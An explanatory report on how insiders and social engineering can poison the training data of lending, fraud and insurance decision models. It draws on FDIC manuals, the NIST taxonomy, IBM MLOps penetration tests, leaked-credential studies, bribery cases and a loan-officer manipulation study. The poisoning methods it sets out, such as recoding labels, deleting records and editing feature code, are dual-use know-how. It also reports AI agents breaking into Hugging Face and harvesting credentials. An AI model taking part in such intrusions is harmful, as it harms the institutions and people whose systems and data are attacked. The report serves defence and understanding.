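# Poisoning the training data of deployed decision models through insiders and social engineering

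## Decision models, their training data and what poisoning means

Data poisoning means deliberately altering, adding or removing the records a machine-learning model learns from, in order to change what it learns. It matters most for decision models, which are trained models in live use whose output approves, refuses, scores or flags a case. Banks use them to grant loans and stop suspicious payments, insurers to pick out claims for investigation, and online platforms and public bodies to flag accounts or people. A decision model learns from training data, a store of past cases. Each case has features, which are recorded facts such as an income or the size of a payment, and usually a label, which is the recorded outcome, such as "defaulted" or "fraud".

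Anyone who can change those past cases can change later decisions without touching the model. Some people can do this as part of their job, such as the clerk who codes a loan as repaid, the investigator who closes a fraud alert, or the contractor who cleans the data. These insiders are employees, contractors or suppliers with legitimate access to the data, the labels or the model. Outsiders can reach the same records through social engineering, which means deceiving, bribing or pressuring a person into giving access or making a change. What either group can achieve depends on how an institution builds and updates its model, and lending is a good example.

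### One loan application, from form to retraining

When someone applies for a credit card, the bank's records typically include the signed application, the borrower's verified identity and evidence of financial capacity, according to *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007). This is a chapter of the examiners' manual published by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks in the United States. The evidence of financial capacity may include a report or score from a credit bureau, a company that collects lenders' reports on borrowers.

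The bank then turns the file into a number. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter whose text also dates from 2007, describes the traditional tool, the scorecard. Each question on the form or the bureau report is a "characteristic", and each possible answer is an "attribute" worth a set number of points. The score is the sum of those points. In an invented example, an applicant gets 20 points for renting a home, 45 for six years with one employer, 90 for a clean payment record and 15 for heavy card debt, for a score of 170. Newer models replace the table of points with large collections of small decision rules or with a neural network, but they also take in features and produce a score.

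The decision depends on the cut-off, the score at which the outcome changes. If the cut-off is 180, the bank refuses this applicant, who is ten points short. The bank chooses the cut-off by weighing the revenue from approving more people against the losses from more bad accounts. Some banks use a band of scores instead of a single cut-off, and staff judge the cases that fall inside it.

If the applicant had passed, the bank would now wait to see whether they repaid. FICO scores, the bureau scores that American lenders use most, rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind in the 24 months after scoring. A bank that builds its own model sorts old accounts into "good" and "bad". In portfolios of low-risk borrowers, a bad account is normally one that is 90 days or more late, has a history of lateness, has adverse public records against it, or has been written off. Banks define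 "bad" differently, and the FDIC notes that a bank's definition for scoring need not match the one it uses in its accounts. So even repayment labels depend on the people who choose the definition and maintain the account records.

The bank uses those labelled accounts to train the next version of the model. Scorecards lose accuracy as the economy shifts and the bank enters new markets. The most common response, and often the easiest, is to move the cut-off. The bank can also narrow the group of people it lends to, or retrain the model by fitting it again on newer cases. According to the FDIC, a development sample normally holds at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 refused applicants, though many are far larger. In a sample of the minimum size, a poisoning rate (the share of training records that the attacker controls) of 1 per cent of the good and bad accounts is only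 20 records.

Many financial models now run on a tighter loop than this. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide the life of a financial model into training and updating, deployment, and operation with monitoring and feedback. They worry mainly that the last stage feeds back into the first, so that a model's outputs shape its later inputs and a small distortion can persist and grow.

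### Where labels come from, and why some never arrive

In lending, the label comes from whether the borrower repaid. A card payment is labelled as fraud when the cardholder disputes it or when an investigator looking into an alert rules it fraudulent. Payments that nobody questions generally count as legitimate. Either label can be wrong, since a customer may overlook a small theft or dispute a purchase that a relative made. For insurance claims, the label usually records the judgement of an adjuster, the person who assesses a claim and what the insurer owes on it, sometimes with a fraud investigator's finding added. Courts seldom confirm these judgements. An attacker would therefore target the payment ledger in lending, the dispute and alert queues in card fraud, and the adjuster's file in insurance.

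Labels also arrive late. A borrower cannot be 90 days behind on a two-month-old loan, and a lender that wants the full 24-month window has to wait two years for the label. Fraud may not be labeled until the customer reads a statement or an investigator reaches the case, and a contested insurance claim can stay open much longer. The FDIC therefore advises banks to check a new model against other predictions of risk before real outcomes come in. Poisoning can also take a long time to detect, because an altered record has no effect until the model is next retrained, and the bad loans that might expose it appear even later.

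Refused applicants never get a label, because the bank cannot see how someone would have repaid a loan it did not make. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. Let X be an applicant's features, y the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment) and a whether the bank observed the outcome (1 if it did). The labels are "missing at random" if P(a | X, y) = P(a | X), which means that the recorded features fully account for who got a loan. The condition fails when staff act on information outside those features, for example when a lender turns down people with a court judgment against them, although the scorecard has no entry for such judgments and would have passed them.

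This biases the training data, since the model learns only from people an earlier model accepted. It also makes the model look better in testing than it is, because a test on accepted customers leaves out the hardest cases. Lenders try to fill the gap by guessing how refused applicants would have behaved, which is called reject inference. They could instead approve some loans at random and see what happens, but the FDIC calls this prohibitively expensive. Kozodoi and colleagues had a random sample of this kind, from a micro-lending business, as very few earlier researchers did. On that sample, reject inference brought only modest gains. Correcting the test for the missing cases helped more, and using the corrected test to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8 per cent.

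Two consequences for poisoning follow, though Kozodoi and colleagues do not discuss attackers. First, the simplest forms of reject inference label refused applicants with a model trained on accepted ones. The team warns that this can spread errors, so it could also spread falsified labels. Second, corruption that makes a model refuse good borrowers leaves no evidence in the repayment records, because those people get no loan and therefore no label. If the model is instead corrupted into approving bad borrowers, the resulting defaults will eventually provide evidence of the problem.

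### Poisoning, and three things that resemble it

The standard vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its current taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Deleting records, such as a batch of loan defaults, is also poisoning.

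The applicant with 170 points got only 15 of them for heavy card debt, because many past borrowers with heavy card debt had defaulted, say 100 out of 500. If someone with access to the ledger recodes 50 of those defaults as repaid, the group's default rate falls from 20 per cent to 10, and at the next retraining heavy card debt earns more points, say 30. The same applicant then scores 185 and passes, as does everyone like them, without any false answer on the form or fault in the software.

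The applicant could also have reached 185 by overstating the years spent with one employer. This is evasion, which means disguising a new case so that an unchanged model misjudges it. Evasion happens after training and alters one decision at a time. However, a doctored application that succeeds will later enter the training data. It counts as poisoning only if the applicant meant to influence the model's training.

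A person with access to the live system could also change 15 to 30 directly in the table. Vassilev and colleagues call direct control of a model's parameters "model poisoning". They find it mostly in federated learning, where several organisations train one model together by exchanging updates, and in the supply of ready-made models by outside firms. The FDIC expects banks to ensure that only approved staff can alter a model's code. Comparing the live model with the approved version would expose an edited table but not the recoded defaults, because the bank's own approved procedure produced the poisoned scorecard.

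Honest errors are also common in training data. The FDIC notes that some banks have not reported customers' credit limits to the bureaus. A bureau's model may then use a customer's highest past balance in place of the missing limit, which makes the customer look closer to the limit and can lower the score. Vassilev and colleagues leave such flaws out of their taxonomy, which covers only adversaries. But a loan wrongly recorded as "repaid" affects a model the same way whether someone mistyped the entry or was bribed to make it, so proving poisoning requires evidence of who changed the record, when, and who gained.

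### What an attacker wants, knows and controls

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on predictive models by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's aim, capabilities and knowledge. They list three aims. An "availability breakdown" degrades the model so much overall that its owner can no longer rely on it. An "integrity violation" makes the model give the answers the attacker wants, which in poisoning usually means wrong answers on chosen cases and normal answers on the rest. A "privacy compromise" extracts information about the model or its data and has little to do with poisoning. A resentful employee might settle for general damage, but someone with a loan or a claim at stake wants particular decisions, and a visible failure would only draw attention.

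An attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", where they know everything, including the training data, to "black-box", where they know almost nothing and can at most submit cases and see the results. Anything in between is "gray-box". Researchers study white-box attackers mainly as a worst case, since few outsiders could know that much.

The taxonomy has six entries for capability. Five are things an attacker may control or use: training data, the model's parameters, the new cases given to the model, the source code, and access to submit queries. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction, under which the attacker can add records to the training data but cannot choose their labels.

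That restriction applies to the outsiders in most documented incidents. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted near-copies of a family of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious files, until it misclassified the family. Both groups could only submit data, and both relied on a system that kept updating itself on whatever it received. Vassilev and colleagues judge poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over training.

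An insider starts with that control. An adjuster writes the labels, so does not have to craft a claim that a colleague will innocently mislabel. A data engineer's ordinary work may provide the knowledge assumed in the white-box worst case, including the features, the algorithm and the date of the next retraining. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, notes that people inside an organisation, including intruders, can quietly place a few poisoned samples straight into the training set. An intruder may have the same access as an employee, but the employee also has permission, and the change looks like routine work.

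Vassilev and colleagues observe that a targeted attack is simple if the attacker controls the labels, because the model will learn the desired label from several inserted records that carry it. Researchers therefore concentrate on the harder problem of attackers who don't control the labels, and have tested those attacks almost entirely on images. These results are a poor guide to what an insider at a bank could do, and they probably understate it. However, most insiders can reach only a small part of the records, and a well-kept system logs who made each change.

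### Counting a model's mistakes

Most claims about an attack or a defence depend on two rates. The counts below are invented and cover 10,000 card payments, 100 of them fraudulent.

| | Flagged by the model | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate payments | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of real positive cases, here frauds, that the model catches, which is 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that it wrongly flags, which is 99 out of 9,900, or 1 per cent. Accuracy is nearly useless for rare events, because this model is right 98.8 per cent of the time and a model that never flagged anything would be right 99 per cent of the time. A low false positive rate can also mislead, since 99 of the 179 payments the model flagged were legitimate. Lowering the score at which the model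 flags a payment will normally catch more fraud but also flag more legitimate payments.

General damage shows up in these figures. If poisoning cut recall from 80 per cent to 50, anyone watching would notice, and Vassilev and colleagues say that routine performance measures usually reveal attacks of this kind. But an insider may need only two fraudulent payments to pass, both of which the clean model would have caught. Recall then drops to 78 per cent. With 100 frauds in the sample, chance alone typically moves recall by about four percentage points between samples, so an observer could not tell this drop from ordinary variation. If the insider has also recorded the two payments as legitimate, the bank counts 78 frauds caught out of 98 and reports a recall of 79.6 per cent.

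## Who can change the training data, and how outsiders reach them

Many people can alter a lender's records between the application form and the retrained model. The table lists, in order, who can normally add, change or delete records at each stage and what check usually applies. Institutions arrange this differently, so the table describes a typical lender.

| Step | Who can write | Usual check |
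|---|---|---|
| Data entry | Branch and call-centre staff, brokers, applicants using an online form | Supporting documents, the bureau report, a second reader for large loans |
| Labelling | Collections clerks, fraud investigators, adjusters, customers who dispute payments, outside labelling firms | Matching against money received, a supervisor's review of a sample |
| Storage | Database administrators, data engineers, programs with their own accounts | Access permissions and logs |
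| Feature calculation | Data engineers and data scientists | A colleague's review of code changes |
| Sampling and cleaning | The data scientists who assemble the training set | Written documentation, a separate validation team |
| Supplier data | Credit bureaus, watchlist providers and the firms that report to them | Contract terms, automatic checks for missing or malformed values |
| Retraining jobs | Machine-learning engineers, the automated account that runs the job | Tests of the new model before release |

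### What a change at each step would affect

A branch employee who enters a false income changes one lending decision immediately and one training record later. Some loan officers have falsified applications to get particular loans approved, but this is a slow way to poison a model. Suppose a bank develops its model on 2,000 accounts drawn at random from 40,000 old ones. A branch employee would have to falsify about 400 files to control 1 per cent of the sample.

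Changing labels gives an attacker more leverage, because labels record the outcome the model is trained to predict. In the scorecard example, recoding 50 defaults halved a group's default rate. FINOS, an industry foundation for open-source software in finance, says a typical attack on a financial model is to mark fraudulent transactions as legitimate. Loan labels have some protection, since a loan coded as repaid should match money in the bank's accounts. A fraud investigator's finding or an adjuster's judgement has no such record to check it against, so only another person's opinion can contradict it.

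Platforms and insurers also pay outside firms to label cases such as reported posts or photographs of damaged cars. The client sends a batch, the supplier's workers label it, and the supplier uploads the finished file. Suppliers commonly give the same item to several workers and mix in items with known answers, so a single dishonest worker has little influence. Someone who controls the upload account has far more influence because they can rewrite the file after these checks. Hershkovitz counts labelling pipelines among the targets that even attackers with few resources could plausibly reach.

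Anyone who edits stored data directly bypasses the rules of the application that normally manages it. A claims system may require two signatures to reverse a fraud finding, but an administrator can edit the underlying table without either. The administrator can also change any record, old or new. Anything else a company keeps in an open database has the same weakness. For example, a modeller at the hedge fund Two Sigma altered stored model settings this way.

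Changing one line of the code that calculates features can alter thousands of records. Suppose the code labels borrowers as having "heavy card debt" if they use more than 80 per cent of their total credit limit. If an engineer changes it to count only cards opened in the past two years, many indebted borrowers move into the low-debt group, and the model loses much of its ability to tell the groups apart. If the same code prepares new applications for scoring, the change also affects current decisions. A reviewer would see the edit but might take it for a reasonable business choice.

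Whoever selects and cleans the sample can poison the model without falsifying any records. In the scorecard example, 100 of 500 borrowers with heavy card debt had defaulted. If a data scientist removes 50 of those defaults as supposed duplicates, the group's default rate falls to 50 out of 450, or about 11 per cent. Recoding the same 50 as repaid would have lowered it only slightly further, to 10 per cent. Removing them leaves the ledger accurate, so an auditor who checks only the ledger will find nothing wrong.

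A single change to a supplier's data can reach many institutions. FINOS points to credit references, market data and the watchlists banks use to screen customers. A bank can reject a file with missing fields, but it usually cannot see who at the supplier changed a value that looks normal.

Finally, the retraining job has settings that specify which table it reads and which dates it includes. Anyone who can edit those settings can point the job at an altered copy without changing the official data. If the bank then tests the new model on cases from the same copy, the test will not expose the change. FINOS considers the risk of poisoning higher for systems that keep learning from new, unvalidated data, since fraudsters can systematically feed them misleading cases.

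### What IBM's testers reached with stolen logins

An outsider who steals an employee's login gains that employee's write access. X-Force Red, an IBM team that attacks companies' systems to test them, has studied how far this access extends into model training. *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* (Hawkins and Thompson, January 2025) examined three commercial platforms, Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google Cloud Vertex AI. MLOps (machine learning operations) is the work of building, releasing and maintaining models. An MLOps platform can hold datasets, training jobs and finished models in one place, so one stolen account may give access to items in several rows of the table.

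Every attack in the study starts with valid credentials, such as a password or a token (a string of characters that software accepts in place of a password). In the Azure example, the attacker tricks a data scientist into approving a sign-in and receives a token in the data scientist's name. In the BigML example, the attacker finds a key that someone left in public source code. In the Vertex AI example, the attacker takes over an employee's computer through a phishing message, moves across the company network to a machine-learning engineer's workstation and copies the engineer's token.

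In these examples the attacker goes on to steal a dataset or a model. Hawkins and Thompson demonstrate poisoning in a longer whitepaper and define it as adding the attacker's data to the raw data or editing the training set directly. They also found few public rules for detecting misuse of these platforms. According to *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on such pipelines, companies under pressure to release models quickly often give security too little attention.

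In a follow-up, *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins described seven scenarios the team had carried out for clients. In one, the testers got in by phishing, took a data scientist's login from a workstation, and opened a notebook (a document that combines code with notes) containing a plain-text password for the server that tracks the company's models. In another, they altered training code in the company's code repository. Training environments often fetch new code automatically, and when this one ran the altered version, the testers gained control of the machine. Such machines often hold more passwords, including some for the company's main data stores, and sometimes the training data itself.

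Hawkins also lists the smallest set of permissions each attack needs. To replace a model on SageMaker, Amazon's platform, the stolen account needed write access to the storage that held the model files, but only read access to SageMaker itself. A company could therefore restrict SageMaker carefully and still let an attacker replace the model through the storage.

In these authorised tests, the poisoning that Hawkins shows in detail replaced a finished model file with one that ran the testers' commands, rather than altering training records. The research shows that a thief can reach the places where training data is stored, but not that a bank's model learned from altered data. Hawkins also published searches that detect when one account lists the models, downloads one and writes a new file back within 24 hours. An engineer doing this as normal work would trigger the same alert, so the searches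 are better suited to detecting stolen accounts than dishonest employees.

### Credentials left in public

Some outsiders can get in using working credentials that employees have published by mistake. The best-measured examples come from Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing AI models and datasets. In late 2023, Lanyado searched Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,681 valid tokens (*+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, 2023). Of these, 655 had write permission, including 77 that could write to an organisation's account. The tokens gave Lanyado write access to 14 datasets, each with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. Lanyado also created an empty test repository inside Meta's account for its Llama models. Many of the organisations revoked their tokens the day they learned of the exposure.

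Three years later, Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face, some 815,000 repositories. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports that the scan found 221,303 live credentials of all kinds, including 787 Hugging Face tokens, 237 with write access and 70 with administrator rights over an organisation. These figures do not show that things improved after 2023, because Lanyado searched code as well as datasets.

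Most of the Hugging Face tokens had leaked elsewhere and ended up in other people's collections of web pages or code. But Ayrey traced 63 to owners who had published their own tokens, often the ones they used for uploading. A data-labelling supplier had left the upload tokens for its corporate account in datasets it published, and that account could rewrite a finished file of labels. Hugging Face scans new uploads and emails the owner when it finds a working secret. It automatically cancels Hugging Face tokens for paying enterprise organisations, but other owners have to act on the email, and many had not.

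In one leak, someone pasted code containing a live cloud key for a Brazilian lending company into a chatbot, and the conversation became part of a public dataset that others copied about 18 times. Ayrey's team confirmed only that such keys worked and did not read any stored data. It found no evidence that anyone had used the keys to change a dataset.

Microsoft's AI researchers made a related mistake when they posted a link on GitHub for downloading image-recognition models. According to *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, by Wiz, the security company that found the link, it opened the whole storage account and let anyone overwrite or delete its files. The researchers posted the link in July 2020 and extended it in October 2021 to expire in 2051. Microsoft cancelled it in June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it. The account looked private throughout, because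 users create such links on their own computers and Microsoft's cloud keeps no record of them.

Microsoft (2023) disclosed that its own scanner had detected the link, but that the alert had been wrongly marked as a false positive. Its investigation found no risk to customers, and neither company reported any altered files.

Wiz examined 50 AI companies and found that 65 per cent had leaked working secrets on GitHub, according to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*. At one of them, the leaked keys gave access to private training datasets, according to TechRepublic's *AI Giants Accidentally Leaking Secrets on GitHub*. Reading a dataset does not poison it, but it could give an attacker much of the knowledge that researchers usually assume only a worst-case adversary has.

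In July 2026 intruders broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the dataset exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploads, which let the intruders run their code on one of the company's machines. From there they collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole campaign.

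The agents reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several of its credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but that finding does not cover the internal ones. The dataset in this case was used to break in. The case still matters to institutions that accept files from suppliers, because a file can be used to attack the system that reads it as well as the model that learns from it.

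### Stolen accounts and deceived help desks

A help desk can give an attacker a working login without any technical attack. Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that this happened in August 2023, when an attacker phoned the help desk run by its contractor Cognizant and the agent reset passwords without checking the caller's identity. Cognizant replied that it had provided only a narrow help-desk service and had done so reasonably. The intrusion disrupted Clorox's production, and the lawsuit concerns business losses rather than altered training data. An attacker who impersonated a bank's data engineer in the same way would get the kind of login that X-Force Red's tests began with.

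### Bribed support and marketplace staff

An outsider can bribe someone who has legitimate access. In a filing to US regulators, Coinbase (2025), an American cryptocurrency exchange, reported that someone had paid several support workers outside the United States to copy customer information from its systems, including names, addresses, images of identity documents and transaction histories. Criminals used the stolen details to pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to send them money. Coinbase refused a $20 million demand and first estimated its costs at $180 million to $400 million.

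The bribed workers needed access to customer accounts for their jobs, so permissions alone would not have stopped them. In the months before the extortion email of 11 May 2025, Coinbase's monitoring had caught individual workers looking at accounts without a business reason, and the company had dismissed them. It recognised the cases as one campaign only after the email. According to its *Notice of Data Breach*, Coinbase then spent more on detecting insider threats and began opening a support centre in the United States. Low pay may have made the workers easier to bribe. White, who writes a newsletter on the cryptocurrency industry, cites reports that the support staff earned less than $5,000 a year.

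The case led to an arrest in India in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025). It also led to a lawsuit against TaskUs, the outsourcing company whose employees allegedly took the bribes. Perera's *TaskUs Trims Claims From Coinbase Breach Suit* (2026) reported that a New York judge had narrowed the suit. Another contractor improperly viewed the data of about 30 customers, according to TechRadar's *Coinbase reveals insider breach did take place, customer info compromised* (2026). The insiders in these incidents took data, and Coinbase reported no altered records. However, a support supplier may also handle disputes or fraud alerts, and an attacker could approach the staff who label them in the same way.

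According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (2020), consultants to independent sellers paid bribes totaling more than $100,000 to at least ten Amazon employees and contractors from 2017 onwards. One of the bribed workers, a seller-support associate in Hyderabad, later left the company and recruited former colleagues. Bribed staff reinstated suspended sellers and products, including food supplements that Amazon had removed after safety complaints and electronics that it had flagged as flammable. They also suspended competitors' accounts and leaked confidential information about Amazon's search, review and enforcement systems. The reinstated products and sellers earned more than $100 million in sales.

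Two of the six defendants later pleaded guilty, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Two New Yorkers plead guilty in scheme to bribe Amazon employees*. According to the indictment, some employees approved appeals they had helped to write. These approvals matter for labels because they lacked an independent reviewer.

Prosecutors described altered decisions and stolen information, and did not allege that anyone had altered training data. The altered decisions may still have affected training data, because an approved appeal leaves a record that the seller was legitimate. If Amazon trained an enforcement model on past appeals, each corrupt approval would add a false label to the training data, even though the consultants wanted only to get that seller back online.

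### Fraudulent hires and pressure on reviewers

Some outsiders gain access by getting hired. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean IT workers get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies. The US Department of Justice said the workers used stolen American identities and that Chapman kept their employers' laptops at her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. The scheme brought in about $17 million, mostly in wages. The FBI has warned that some North Korean IT workers also copied company code and demanded money for it.

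Identity checks at hiring failed, as did the assumption that a company laptop is in the same place as its user. The Chapman case concerned wages and stolen identities, and prosecutors did not allege that training data was altered. But an impostor hired as a data engineer would have ordinary write access to storage and feature code, and security staff would have no stolen login to look for.

Pressure can also come from an institution's own managers. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, two former adjusters for a contractor of the insurer State Farm alleged that the company had told adjusters to record wind damage, which State Farm paid for, as flood damage, which a federal programme paid for. A jury found State Farm liable for a false claim over one house, as the US Supreme Court noted in a 2016 opinion on the case. The adjusters answered to the company that gained from their findings, so nobody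 independent was there to object.

This case is closer to poisoning than the bribery cases are, because the falsified item was the recorded outcome. But the court was concerned with the payment, and the case did not involve a model trained on the claims. A model trained on such files would tend to classify storm damage as flooding, even after the pressure had stopped.

### False reports that become labels

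Where customers supply the labels, an attacker may not need an insider. Anyone can open a Gmail account, and the spam filter learns when users mark messages as "spam" or "not spam". Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that spammers had used large numbers of accounts to report their own spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Unlike the bribery cases, these attacks directly targeted training labels. Bursztein described them as attempts to skew the filter and did not say how much extra spam got through, so they are evidence of intent and method more than of lasting damage.

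Sellers in the Amazon scheme also used false reports against competitors. One defendant, Hadis Nuhanovic, paid bribes and directed false complaints about rival sellers, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Amazon seller and consultant sentenced to 20 months in prison*. Others posted sham negative reviews, according to the IRS's *Brooklyn, NY, consultant for Amazon sellers sentenced to home detention and fine*, and stolen information about Amazon's algorithms helped them post these. The complaints were meant to affect rivals' listings immediately, and the court documents include nothing about their effect on any model.

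Attackers can exploit card disputes in the same way. Suppose a shop takes 1,000 card payments in a month, 10 of them fraudulent. If a competitor recruits 40 honest customers to dispute their purchases falsely, the bank's records will show 50 frauds, and the shop's recorded fraud rate will rise from 1 per cent to 5 per cent. After the next retraining, the model will tend to flag the shop's honest customers more often. The reverse scheme is easier still. If accomplices let a criminal use their cards and never complain, the fraudulent payments stay labelled as legitimate.

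## Documented tampering in lending, trading and policing

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examines 242,011 consumer loan applications from more than 1,000 branches of a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. A little-used system had kept entries that the bank's official records discarded, so the researchers could compare falsified records with the figures they replaced, which is rarely possible. The bank lent only on hard information, meaning facts that an outsider can check, such as a salary or a credit score. This approach is commonly thought to leave staff no room for favouritism.

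### A second try at the score

The bank rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) by combining five scores. One came from a credit bureau, one from traits such as age and sex, two from the customer's history with the bank, and one, the financial score, from the applicant's income, costs, assets and liabilities. The bank turned the scores into a probability of default, PD = 1 / (1 + exp(α + Σs)), where α is a constant and Σs is the sum of the five scores, so a higher score means a lower probability. Loan officers typed in the applicant's details themselves.

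The system rejected any application rated worse than the cut-off, and the officer could not overrule it. But the officer could change any of the figures and ask for a new rating. Berg and colleagues call each rating request a scoring trial. They counted 442,255 trials, an average of 1.83 per application, and one application went through 69.

Officers had good reason to try again. Their bonuses, worth up to 25 per cent of salary, depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. The average fee for a completed loan was about 20 times what an officer gained from improving a customer's rating by one notch, so officers gained most by getting customers over the cut-off. The bank ranked its officers at least weekly. Once an officer had made a loan, another department took it over. Risk staff later checked the paperwork for a random sample of loans, but nobody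 checked each loan before approval.

On 1 January 2009 the bank tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11 because of the financial crisis, but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. This gave the researchers a natural experiment, because customers rated 12, 13 or 14 would have passed in December and failed in January. The average number of trials rose from 1.93 to 2.76 for customers first rated 12. It fell from 3.23 to 2.73 for those first rated 15, who had gone from just missing the cut-off to missing it by four notches. It hardly changed for customers rated 1 to 10. Berg and colleagues found roughly 30 per cent more trials when the first rating missed the cut-off, after allowing for differences between customers, loans and officers.

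Between the first trial and the last, officers changed the rating almost entirely through the financial score, the part that was easiest to manipulate. Ratings that failed at first improved by 0.63 of a notch on average, compared with 0.02 for ratings that passed at first. Nearly 16 per cent of the initial failures later passed, about 5,600 applications or 2.3 per cent of the total, though some of these will have been honest corrections.

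### The loan of 4 May 2009

In one such application, a customer wanted to borrow €4,000 and had assets of €1,800 and monthly costs of €1,080. The officer never changed these figures. The other entries were as follows.

| Time | Monthly income | Liabilities | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16:03:24 | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | Rejected by the system |
| 16:14:28 | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | Rejected by the system |
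| 16:15:00 | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Passed, then rejected by the officer |
| 16:15:31 | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | Rejected by the system |
| 16:16:23 | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Accepted |

On the fourth attempt the officer entered €19,000, which could have been an honest correction. The system refused the loan, and 52 seconds later the officer changed the figure back to €10,000 and booked the loan. Berg and colleagues conclude that €10,000 was clearly not a correction of an earlier mistake.

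The bank's official systems kept only the last trial and deleted the others. Only one risk-management system archived every trial, but officers generally didn't know about it and the risk department had rarely used it. The official file would have shown a customer with €10,000 of debts and an acceptable rating, but not that the same officer had entered debts of €23,000 thirteen minutes earlier.

### Did the repeated trials matter?

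An officer might retype a figure for innocent reasons, such as a misread payslip or a debt the customer had just paid off. If all the changes were innocent, loans with many trials should have defaulted about as often as other loans with the same final rating. Berg and colleagues tested this by comparing default rates in the first 12 months among the 116,969 applications that became loans.

| Final rating and period | Defaults, one or two trials | Defaults, more than two trials |
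|---|---|---|
| 14, at the cut-off, before January 2009 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| 12, two notches clear of it, before January 2009 | 5.20% | 5.69% |
| 11, at the cut-off, from January 2009 | 7.83% | 10.11% |
| 9, two notches clear of it, from January 2009 | 2.77% | 2.60% |

The difference was statistically significant at the cut-off but disappeared two notches away, where officers had nothing to gain from another attempt. Across all loans, after controls, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of trials was associated with a rise in the default rate of 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, or 12 to 16 per cent of the average rate of 2.49 per cent.

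Two further results point to manipulation. Defaults were higher when the trials followed one another quickly, which suggests that officers were adjusting figures without going back to the customer. Defaults were also higher when officers had lowered a customer's liabilities or costs, but not when they had raised income or assets. An officer would need a document to support added income but could remove a debt by leaving it out.

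For anyone building a model, the most useful finding by Berg and colleagues is that the initial rating helped to predict default, but the change in rating between the first and last trials did not. That change would have helped if later trials had added better information, so the bank had deleted a more accurate rating than the one it kept.

The researchers inferred manipulation from patterns across many loans, and did not interview officers or compare their entries with customers' actual debts. They studied one bank during a recession. The count of trials probably misses some of the manipulation, since busier officers' loans defaulted more often even at the same number of trials. Berg and colleagues suspect that experienced officers needed fewer attempts to get the result they wanted. The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*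 (2020), describes manipulation as widespread among loan officers. Low performers manipulated more towards the end of the year, and the bonus scheme cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

### What a refitted model would learn

Berg and colleagues did not refit the bank's model, so the following is an inference from their findings. The bank set its default probabilities using past defaults, and a refit would normally use data from the official systems. Those data would pair a true label (whether the customer defaulted) with a false feature (debts of €10,000).

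Suppose a bank has 1,000 past borrowers. Of the 600 with small debts, 5 per cent (30) defaulted, and of the 400 with large debts, 12 per cent (48) defaulted. If officers had understated the debts of 100 borrowers in the second group, who also defaulted at 12 per cent, the records would show 700 borrowers with small debts and 42 defaults, or 6 per cent, and 300 with large debts and 36 defaults, still 12 per cent. The gap between the groups would fall from seven percentage points to six, and a model refitted to these records would give debt less weight.

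The model would now treat customers who really have small debts as riskier than they are, and the gap in predicted risk between them and customers with large debts would be smaller than it should be. The total number of defaults would still be 78, so a check of whether the model predicts the right number overall would find nothing wrong. In the earlier scorecard example, by contrast, someone recoded defaults as repaid, which lowered the apparent risk of a whole group.

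The suspicious entries in the bank's data bunched at the cut-off, where a small error in the model changes decisions. Such bunching is one of the patterns that detection tests search for. After January 2009, loans rated 11 defaulted at 7.83 per cent if they had one or two trials and at 10.11 per cent if they had more. A model trained on the pooled records would assign all borrowers at that rating a default rate between the two, which might lead the bank to turn away honest borrowers.

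The bank could move the cut-off again, which the FDIC describes as the most common way to deal with a scorecard that is losing accuracy. But in this bank the officers' extra trials moved with the cut-off, so tightening it would have cut out one group of doubtful loans and given officers a reason to falsify the next. Changing the incentives or the staff seems more promising. Berg and colleagues cite earlier research which found that rotating loan officers between jobs changes what they report.

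### When the records are true and the lenders change

A lending model can also fail when every entry is accurate. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) examines why the statistical models used by rating agencies and others badly underestimated defaults on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. It covers loans issued in the United States between 1997 and 2006 that lenders had sold on to investors, a practice called securitisation that grew greatly after 2000.

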